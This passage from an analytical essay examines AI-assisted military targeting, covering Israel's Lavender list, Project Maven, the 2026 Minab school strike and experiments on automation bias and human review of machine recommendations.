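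Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) go further in the military's favour, writing in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* that the early reporting of decisions made within seconds was "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They cite only Dwoskin's article for this. The range of review times she reports contradicts any claim that every review lasted seconds, but Abraham's sources said this only about supposed junior militants, and her account of the male-only check supports them. Very short and long reviews probably both happened, and nobody outside the military knows in what proportion. B. also described people setting the confidence threshold, which places more of the responsibility on the commanders but doesn't make any entry on the list more reliable.

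The timeline in the +972 account is also unclear. One source said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others said Lavender's list was approved about two weeks into the war and that the tracking lists kept growing for weeks after that. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully assess the reports unless the military opens its systems to inspection, but it reads the evidence as showing more concern for speed than for accuracy.

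Newer testimony adds more accounts but little independent confirmation. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, describe a documentary for which they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They report that in many cases the target turned out not to have been in the house. But Abraham also wrote the 2024 investigation and had already published some of the testimonies. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* replies that even his earlier sources said strikes were subject to a collateral-damage check. That's true, but the check estimates harm to other people in the building and doesn't test whether the target is a fighter.

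Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock in the early days. If they had divided 37,000 names among themselves and spent an hour on each, they would have finished in a little over two weeks of eight-hour shifts. They also had buildings to assess, and not all of them were analysts, so the work would have taken longer. Even so, the army could have spent more than 20 seconds on each name or attacked fewer people.

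### Affiliation and the legal category

Even a correct label may not make someone a lawful target. The law allows attackers to target members of an organized armed group, but civilians only while they are directly participating in hostilities. The IDF statement likewise refers to members of a group "like the Hamas' military wing" and to people who take a direct part in hostilities. Affiliation with Hamas is a much wider category, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. It can include a clerk, a policeman, a fighter's cousin and a man who left the military wing years ago.

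One of Abraham's sources asked whether someone who helps Hamas "with all sorts of things" but draws no salary is an operative. The legal test is what the person does, and phone contacts are poor evidence of that. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, the legal researcher Emelie Andersin points out that a facial recognition match can establish who a man is, but not whether he is a civilian, or a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Some of the soldiers in Dwoskin's account worried that, although the face matches appeared accurate, nobody was confirming that the people were still active members.

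This problem also affects the 90 percent figure. If the staff who checked the sample counted affiliation as success, they would have counted a policeman flagged by Lavender as a correct label, although in most circumstances he was a civilian. The share of flagged people who were lawful targets could then have been well below 90 percent.

The law also presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. In a population where about 3 percent are fighters, an unknown person is very likely to be a civilian. A score can be a reason to investigate him, and officers first used Lavender this way, as an auxiliary tool. Once they treat the score as an order, he can be targeted without anyone having resolved the doubt about his status.

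### Why later evidence rarely corrects the label

Engineers normally improve a classifier by comparing its outputs with the truth. After a strike on a suspected rocket launcher, photographs of the wreckage may show whether it was a launcher or a lorry. A strike that kills a man in his home leaves no comparable evidence of whether he was a fighter. A rifle would suggest that he was, but its absence proves little, since fighters don't always keep weapons at home. His relatives may have reason to deny that he belonged to an armed group, and the group may have reason to hide that he was a member or to claim him when he wasn't.

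The attacker's records may be unreliable too. In an opinion essay, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) writes that the army's deputy chief of staff described all of the roughly 70,000 dead in Gaza as "terrorists". Andersin cites United Nations figures of at least 64,656 dead, including more than 18,000 children. If staff classified every death that way, their records could never reveal a false positive. If engineers then trained the next model on those records, it would learn from the mistakes as if they were correct identifications.

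Survival doesn't show whether the system classified someone correctly either. A listed man who is never seen fighting may be a civilian or a careful fighter. An unlisted man who fires a rocket shows that the system missed him, so over time a military learns more about the fighters it missed than about the civilians it wrongly listed. Capture can help reveal errors, because a prisoner is alive to contest them and investigators can question him and compare his answers with other evidence. For example, Andersin describes whistleblower testimony that biometric systems in Gaza had flagged civilians as wanted militants, leading to wrongful arrests and interrogations.

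The difficulty is much smaller when the target is a public figure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Israel used a new classified AI platform to search data for clues to the movements of Iran's leaders. Establishing a well-known general's role doesn't require a similarity score, and if he dies, his government will usually have to replace him.

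## Places and objects: outdated records and missed warnings

Buildings and vehicles ought to be easier to identify than members of an armed group, because a photograph can show much of what makes them lawful targets. Three errors can still put the wrong building or vehicle on a target list. An analyst or a program can misread an image, mistaking a lorry for a rocket launcher. Someone can read an image correctly, but the place can change between then and the attack. Or staff can copy a label from a database without looking at any image, and repeat any mistake in it.

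These errors need different checks. Staff who look at the same photograph again may notice that they misread it, but they won't learn that it is out of date. A new photograph won't help if staff rely on the label and never open the photograph.

### Misreading an image

When one of Project Maven's object-recognition models finds a possible target in an image, a yellow box appears around it and an analyst has to confirm or reject the label, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains.

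The best-known measure of the models' accuracy comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that Maven's earliest detections, in drone footage from Somalia, were wrong more than half the time. The models may therefore already have improved somewhat by 2024. The 2024 figures are now dated. CSIS describes dramatic improvement in the wider platform since then but gives no recognition rate, and no newer one seems to be public.

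Although the analysts scored higher, the software can find more targets because analysts never see most of the images. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Suppose a week's images contain 1,000 military vehicles and analysts have time to examine 200. At 84 percent accuracy, they identify 168. Software that processes all 1,000 at 60 percent accuracy identifies 600 and misses or mislabels the other 400. The analysts can then spend their time checking the software's labels.

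Human reviewers are well suited to catching this kind of error because they can see in the image that a "launcher" is a lorry. But if they look only at what the software has boxed, they may overlook a family standing beside a real launcher.

A recognition rate also doesn't show whether a correctly identified object is a lawful target. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance aircraft and sensors were watching the compound. About 300 metres away, Barakat, a farm labourer, was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected their vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The two friends died and Barakat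 lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but object recognition couldn't identify the people in it, which the commander also needed to know. Without Maven, the three men might have driven past unnoticed. The same sensitivity can protect troops. Kraus describes an early raid in which an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. In both cases, the software gave people more to judge during a raid but no extra time to do it.

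One member of the Maven team has argued that ten civilians killed in an American drone strike on a car during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul would have lived if the military had applied AI to its drone feeds sooner. That could be true if the software had detected civilians near the car whom the crew missed, but labeling the car correctly would not have saved them.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a misread image contributed to a particular death. After American airstrikes in Iraq in early 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's computer vision had helped identify the targets. The military later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. These statements don't establish what the software detected or whether it was wrong.

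### Records that nobody updates

For fixed sites, staff can reuse old work from peacetime target databases. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains one with thousands of potential enemy locations. Each location has an identification number and one agency responsible for keeping its entry current, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the software behind this work, the Modernized Integrated Database, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

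An entry can therefore go out of date without anyone misreading an image. The New York Times (2026) reports that when DIA data are old, intelligence officers are meant to get newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and verify the target again. But someone has to decide which of the thousands of entries to update first. The DIA had concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles, and Iran's navy was historically not a top priority.

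Databases caused this kind of error long before Maven existed. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly concluded that a building in Belgrade was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the Chinese embassy, and three Chinese citizens died in the American airstrike. Military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director at the time told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin.

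### How a school stayed on the target list

In satellite images from 2013, the building that later housed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, was part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2016 the building had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The New York Times found that the nearby watchtowers were gone and that the site had gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. An image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a commentator's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

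In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, according to The Decoder. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

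Repeated reviews add little if each one starts from the same label, so five reviewers who all read the same old file may be no better than one. If each reviewer instead looked at new evidence and had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing the playground, all five would miss it only about 3 percent of the time.

The age of the pictures doesn't fully explain the mistake either. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the pitch and the playground had appeared. A careful look at even this outdated image should have raised doubts, so either somebody misread it or people relied on the label without examining the image.

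Three sources told CNN that senior officials had received messages that the intelligence behind the Iranian target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026). The New Arab reports that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform and that analysts could not update everything before the war began. The sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency".

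It isn't clear whether a few entries on the list had these alerts or a large share of them did. If most did, a busy officer could not have used the alerts to tell which building had become a school. But the command would still have known from them that its list needed updating, and commanders could have held back unrevised targets near homes and public buildings until someone had looked at recent images. Deferring some of those strikes would have been a military disadvantage, since an enemy under attack can move equipment and people. However, the naval base was a fixed site, and the attackers chose when to start the war.

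Target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target, was another chance to catch the error. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this target.

According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's findings, cuts under Hegseth reduced civilian-protection staff across the Pentagon by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A review might not have caught the mistake, but a specialist who started by asking where the area's schools and clinics were would at least have had a source of information other than the target folder.

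### The strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, teachers at the school began calling parents to collect their children. Many families had 30 minutes or less between the first call and the strike, according to Airwars (2026). The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran places the attack between 10:30 and 11:30 local time. For their report, A/HRC/63/61, its investigators interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, video and weapons analysis.

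The investigators found that Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school twice, a short time apart. The first missile hit the lower floor. The second hit the floor above, to which children had moved. (Other accounts describe three strikes.) The investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base, and ruled out a stray missile or blast damage from the attack on the base. According to the passages in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the school building "was the intended point of impact", meaning that the missiles hit a target someone had approved.

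The UN mission puts the death toll at 156 or more, which matches the count by Iranian officials. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that the officials' count includes 120 children and 26 teachers. Airwars has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. Iranian state media had earlier reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. In April the local prosecutor lowered an earlier total of 168 to 156 after an investigation in which many victims could be identified only from DNA.

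### Human error or misplaced trust in software?

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, attributed the choice of the school to human error, whereas some early commentary had blamed AI. The article cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. In this account, the base had probably been on a target list people had compiled over decades. Analysts overlooked the changes in the satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. AI could have caught the mistake, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

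Officials told The New York Times much the same in March. They had considered whether AI models or other technical tools were at fault, and thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

Other accounts give Maven a larger part. Klare writes that the school was on an AI-generated target list. According to the Washington Post, Maven suggested targets for the campaign and supplied their coordinates. But a former senior defence official told the newspaper that he would be surprised if the building had not already been on a list. Both could be true if people had listed the building earlier and Maven then suggested it again. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* raises the possibility that software passed on the DIA's old label with "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who sees a ranked entry with precise coordinates may assume that somebody has recently checked the site.

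In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review had described outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command personnel had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" goes beyond these findings, in which overreliance on AI is one of several causes.

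Albergotti's explanation in Semafor is mainly about where the wrong label came from, while Bloomberg's is more about why nobody corrected it, so both can be true. There is strong evidence that people created the error and left it in the database. The evidence for overreliance is weaker because it comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished review, but it fits the reported pace of the work. CSIS cites an exercise in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. A cell that small has far fewer people who might notice a playground.

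Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Former officials who spoke to O'Connor thought the AI systems in the war had largely performed as programmed. If Maven was meant to organize the data it received, it could have worked as designed and still contributed to the strike, because some of its users believed it did more than that. The planners in 1999 made a similar assumption about the CIA.

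After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". The update suggests that such an automated check was technically possible, which supports Albergotti's claim that AI could have helped. It doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, since companies often improve products after accidents they weren't responsible for.

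How much software would have helped depends on what it compares. If it compares the DIA entry only with reports based on that entry, it may find no inconsistency. New satellite images or public maps would provide outside evidence. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated cross-check against services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. Public maps have gaps, and an enemy could add a fake school to protect a base, so finding a school on one would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't settle the site's status.

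A command that starts early enough can do this search without overwhelming its staff. At two hours per site, 50 analysts could check 1,000 flagged sites in one 40-hour week.

A stronger reason to doubt that AI would have prevented the strike is that commanders had reportedly already bypassed warnings. An alert reading "this building appears to be a school" would have been harder to dismiss than a warning that a record was old, but someone would still have needed the time to read it and the authority to remove the target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career field and said he could barely find people for it in 2017.

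### Negligence or recklessness

The UN mission's report treats the failure to check as more serious than an administrative mistake. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school. It concluded that the United States had acted recklessly by directing the strikes at the building while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

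Just Security had reached a more cautious conclusion from the preliminary American inquiry. It thought that attacking a fixed site on the basis of years-old data, when public satellite images showed its civilian use, was hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. But it thought a war-crimes prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, was unlikely to succeed, because that generally requires intent and knowledge. It saw a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law as more realistic. It also argued that commanders were unlikely to be liable for their subordinates' crimes without evidence that someone had specifically warned them that the site was misclassified.

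CNN's later report of warnings strengthens the argument for recklessness without fully meeting that condition. A commander who knows that a list is badly out of date knows that some entries may be wrong, but not necessarily that a particular building is a school. How much the warnings matter therefore depends on their wording and who received them.

The mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian military commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. The New York Times and Washington Post accounts of the American inquiry mention no such commander. If this intelligence existed and was recent, an old database label may not fully explain the error, because someone may have looked at current information about the site and still not checked what the building was.

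A State Department official told Yeung that the Trump administration does not find the UN report credible. The official pointed out that the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, after accusing it of antisemitism. That objection concerns the institution, not the evidence about the building. But Iran did not let the investigators work freely in the country and answered only about a quarter of their requests for information.

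### What the Pentagon has not released

The US military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit its target. Both were complete within a week of the Minab strike and indicated that the US was responsible. In the third stage, analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to explain what happened. Nobody had ordered this third stage as of early July, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*.

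The reasons are in dispute. One of Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon was "in damage control". The previous year, a third-stage assessment had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the head of the DIA later lost his job. A US official said instead that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage because the incident needed a fuller inquiry by someone outside the agencies involved.

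That investigator gave Central Command a report in April. The official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years. Meanwhile, Cohen's sources said, Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interview findings, which could have helped commanders still carrying out strikes on Iran avoid similar mistakes. In September a Pentagon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the incident remained under investigation, while officials said the full report had been nearly complete for months.

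The unpublished report could settle some basic questions. One person told the Washington Post that the building had been listed as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Neither matches the account of a naval facility. It's unclear who approved the target, whether that person saw the warnings, and whether Maven displayed the age of the intelligence. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed whether anyone looked at a recent picture of the building before the missile launch.

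## Why human reviewers accept or reject what the machine says

Before the Minab strike, some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and it didn't. Failing to act when a machine raises no alarm is one form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists call this an error of omission. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a lorry that the software has mislabelled as a rocket launcher.

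People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than their own judgment. An analyst may be showing it if good software labels a building a clinic but she keeps it on the target list because it looks like a barracks to her.

A single wrong decision doesn't prove that a reviewer trusts the software too much or too little. If the software is right 95 times in 100 and she has no other evidence, it is reasonable for her to accept its labels, even though some will be wrong. Bias means trusting the software more than its record justifies, so measuring bias requires knowing that record.

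### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people wrongly rejecting a machine's output. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgment instead.

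The Navy's investigation found that the system's recordings showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an attack from the air. Some of them seem to have misread the information, rather than reading it correctly and distrusting it.

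During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries accepted their systems' misidentification of friendly aircraft as missiles and shot them down. On 23 March, one battery's software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the signal that should have marked the aircraft as friendly did not get through. The crew believed the missile was coming at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq after the system displayed the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

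The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This approach makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when a crew that hesitates may die. But over Iraq there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, so misclassifying even a small share of them could produce a dangerous number of false alarms.

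More trust in the system's data might have saved the passengers of Flight 655, but it would not have helped the Tornado's crew. Neither group of operators could see the aircraft, and both had minutes at most to identify it. An armed force that responds to one of these accidents by telling its operators to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, may make the other kind of accident more likely.

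### Why reliable software makes reviewers less watchful

Checking takes effort every time but helps only when the software is wrong. If one label in 100 is wrong, a reviewer checks 99 correct ones for each wrong one. After a few hundred, she may look less carefully, or look only for details that fit the label. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by the health-informatics researchers David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Current AI's mistakes are also often plausible, so a quick look is less likely to catch them.

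More accurate software can still be safer, even if its reviewers become less careful. Suppose a mediocre system gets 100 of 1,000 entries wrong and its wary reviewers catch 80 of them, leaving 20 errors. A better system gets ten wrong and its relaxed reviewers catch only two, leaving eight.

The danger comes when conditions change. If the enemy starts using decoys and the better system now gets 100 entries wrong, reviewers who still catch only one error in five will miss 80. They formed their habits when the system performed better, and they may not learn that it has got worse until someone investigates the strikes.

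### Identifying aircraft with a machine's advice

Much of the direct evidence on military tasks comes from one experiment, run on two very different groups. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports its results for 9,000 adults in nine countries. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

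Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds per round. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described either source as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and some rounds had no advice.

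In a survey of 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn found that those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more and levelled off among those with the strongest AI backgrounds. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make them more overconfident. But only 25 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so we can learn little from the survey about real experts.

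Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice for themselves. The survey group switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 9.0 percent of these rounds, and the cadets in 3.9 percent. The advice was wrong in only about half the rounds. For those rounds alone, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, age and sex, the researchers estimated rates of 18.2 percent for the survey group and 8.3 percent for the cadets, with 95 percent confidence intervals that don't overlap (15.0 to 21.3 and 4.4 to 12.1).

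Across all the rounds, the cadets also changed their answers more often for a well-tested adviser (8.5 percent of the time) than for one still in testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference. The young people from the public sample barely distinguished between the two levels of testing. The cadets' response was sensible given what the researchers had told them, but the label "extensively tested" did not predict accuracy in this experiment. A supplier's overconfident claims could mislead an officer in the same way.

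Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making explains the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. Someone who can see that the tail is the wrong shape can reject bad advice without special training in AI. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a small course bonus, and they took the test three years after the public did.

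The experiment is weaker evidence on algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1 percent of trials and the cadets in 44.4 percent, and they conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. These figures probably overstate aversion. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials. There should be about 524 trials with AI advice in total, since 236 cadets each did five easy rounds and four of the nine conditions included advice, but the advice would differ from the cadet's first answer in only about half of them. So the count seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the advice matched, which left nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also caution that they can't tell distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer.

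Better evidence of aversion to algorithms comes from work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, cited in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). They found that people preferred human forecasters to an algorithm even when they could see that the algorithm performed better.

### Advice from a robot that was guessing

People deferred much more often in an experiment that gave them nothing to check the advice against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) set up a simulated drone mission with 12 rounds and reminded participants that a mistake could kill children. In each round, participants saw eight greyscale images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot told them whether it agreed,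 and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

The robot introduced itself as fallible, but its advice was in fact random, and it disagreed half the time. In the first experiment, 135 people met either a life-sized robot or a projection of one. They reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases in which it disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 percent overall to 53.8 percent. In the second, 423 people took part online and reversed in 67.3 percent of disagreements. Their accuracy went from 65.0 percent to 41.3 percent, which is worse than tossing a coin. (The robot disagreed regardless of the truth, so when it contradicted people who were right about 65 percent of the time, it was itself wrong about 65 percent of the time.)

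Participants changed their decisions to fire about as often as their identifications. Making the robot more humanlike had only a small effect, and people reversed their answers 65.1 percent of the time even with a plain machine that gave its answer in a text box. When the robot agreed with them, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement carried no information. An officer whose guess happens to match the software's may likewise approve a strike more confidently than the evidence justifies.

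Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and given the robot's real accuracy, it was. But the participants' decisions look more reasonable given what they knew. They were unsure of their first answers, rating their confidence at about 55 out of 100, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves. Nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. Someone who is right 72 percent of the time should switch if she believes her adviser is right more often than that. The experiment shows that people easily trust a machine that much, and that a general warning that it can make mistakes does little to stop them.

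The reversal rates can't be compared directly with those in the aircraft study because the researchers counted different things. Still, the cadets could see wings and tails, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. This difference fits the idea that separate evidence helps a reviewer more than an instruction to be sceptical does.

### Evidence from soldiers and cadets

West Point cadets will become officers, but they aren't experienced targeting staff. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they call for similar tests with sergeants, mid-career officers and other services. They also cite the military researcher Paul Lushenko, who has run an experiment on trust in AI within the US military. He and Robert Sparrow found that cadets trusted AI in theory but held conservative views on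 its proper use and oversight. We can't infer from these attitudes how often someone would catch a wrong target.

In an older survey of people directly involved in air strikes, Schneider and MacDonald found that the controllers who guide aircraft supporting ground troops tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones. Other military personnel disputed the result and said troops were learning to trust drones by using them. If the critics are right, a survey taken when a system is new may be a poor guide to how soldiers treat it a few years later.

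Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied the effects of longer contact. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a realistic command simulation with an adviser that helped with tasks such as validating targets. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. The adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians.

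About half the cadets moved towards the advice, 20 of the 41 advised by the robot and 10 of the 21 advised by the human. The adviser then argued for protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 moved again. Several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but the robot was about as persuasive as the human. With groups this small, the true difference could be as much as 25 percentage points in either direction. The researchers also had no group that reconsidered without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

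The question was about values and had no correct answer, so the result bears more on how officers weigh expected harm than on whether they can spot a lorry mislabelled as a launcher. It does suggest that people can still be swayed by a machine's recommendations after months of working with it.

### What a survey task can't show about combat

About half the advice in the aircraft experiment was wrong, but nobody would knowingly field targeting software that bad. Errors in real use should be rarer, and people stop looking for rare errors. An experiment of 10 or 12 rounds also can't show how a reviewer behaves on her 400th entry after a night without sleep, and a survey participant risks nothing by saying no.

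The task also matters, because a participant can tell whether a wing is tapered by looking at it, whereas judging whether a man belongs to an armed group depends on reports that the reviewer may never see. Fatigue and haste in combat could make officers rely more on software, but they could also be more careful because real people will die. Holbrook's participants showed some of this caution even in a simulation, changing a "civilian" identification less readily than an "enemy" one.

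The West Point results don't include errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. A targeting cell may be more exposed to these errors than to wrong labels. If the software highlights 50 sites in a city but does not flag the school beside one of them, reviewers have no recommendation to reject.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, is sceptical of relying on reviewers at all. In the institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, she argues that there is little reason to think people can catch every mistake by double-checking an AI model. That is surely true, but catching every mistake is too high a bar, since human analysts don't catch all of one another's mistakes either. It would be more useful to know what share of wrong entries working reviewers do catch. A military could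 measure this by adding known errors to the queue during an exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject.

### How much time a reviewer has

In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said of the Iran campaign that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could cut work that had taken hours or even days to seconds. The time people have for each decision depends on how many reviewers there are and how many targets they receive.

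According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran its targeting on Maven with 20 people. If 20 reviewers each worked a 12-hour shift without breaks and faced 1,000 targets in a day, they would have 240 hours in total, or 14.4 minutes per target. If two people had to examine every target, each would have 7.2 minutes for it. A second shift of 20 would double these figures.

Fourteen minutes is far more than the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer reported spending on each name. It is enough time to open a recent image, read a short report and look at a map, but not to request another drone flight and wait for the pictures. Reviewers could divide the time unevenly. If they spent five minutes on each of 900 simple targets, such as isolated radar stations, they would have 99 minutes for each of the remaining 100. This works only if someone can tell which targets are simple,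 and in an old database a school may look like a simple military building.

The average leaves out the work analysts did on targets prepared long before a campaign. If someone checked the folder for such a target properly, a reviewer may only need to confirm on the day that nothing has changed.

Faster software could give reviewers more time. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes the common argument that AI tools can reduce the mental burden on staff. If a program collects the images and reports for a target in seconds, an analyst can use the hour saved to read them. But a command can also use that hour to process more targets. Targets then arrive faster than reviewers can check them, and the queue grows.

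Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists speakers from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Their warning fits the arithmetic above if a command keeps adding targets without adding reviewers.

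### Pressure to approve

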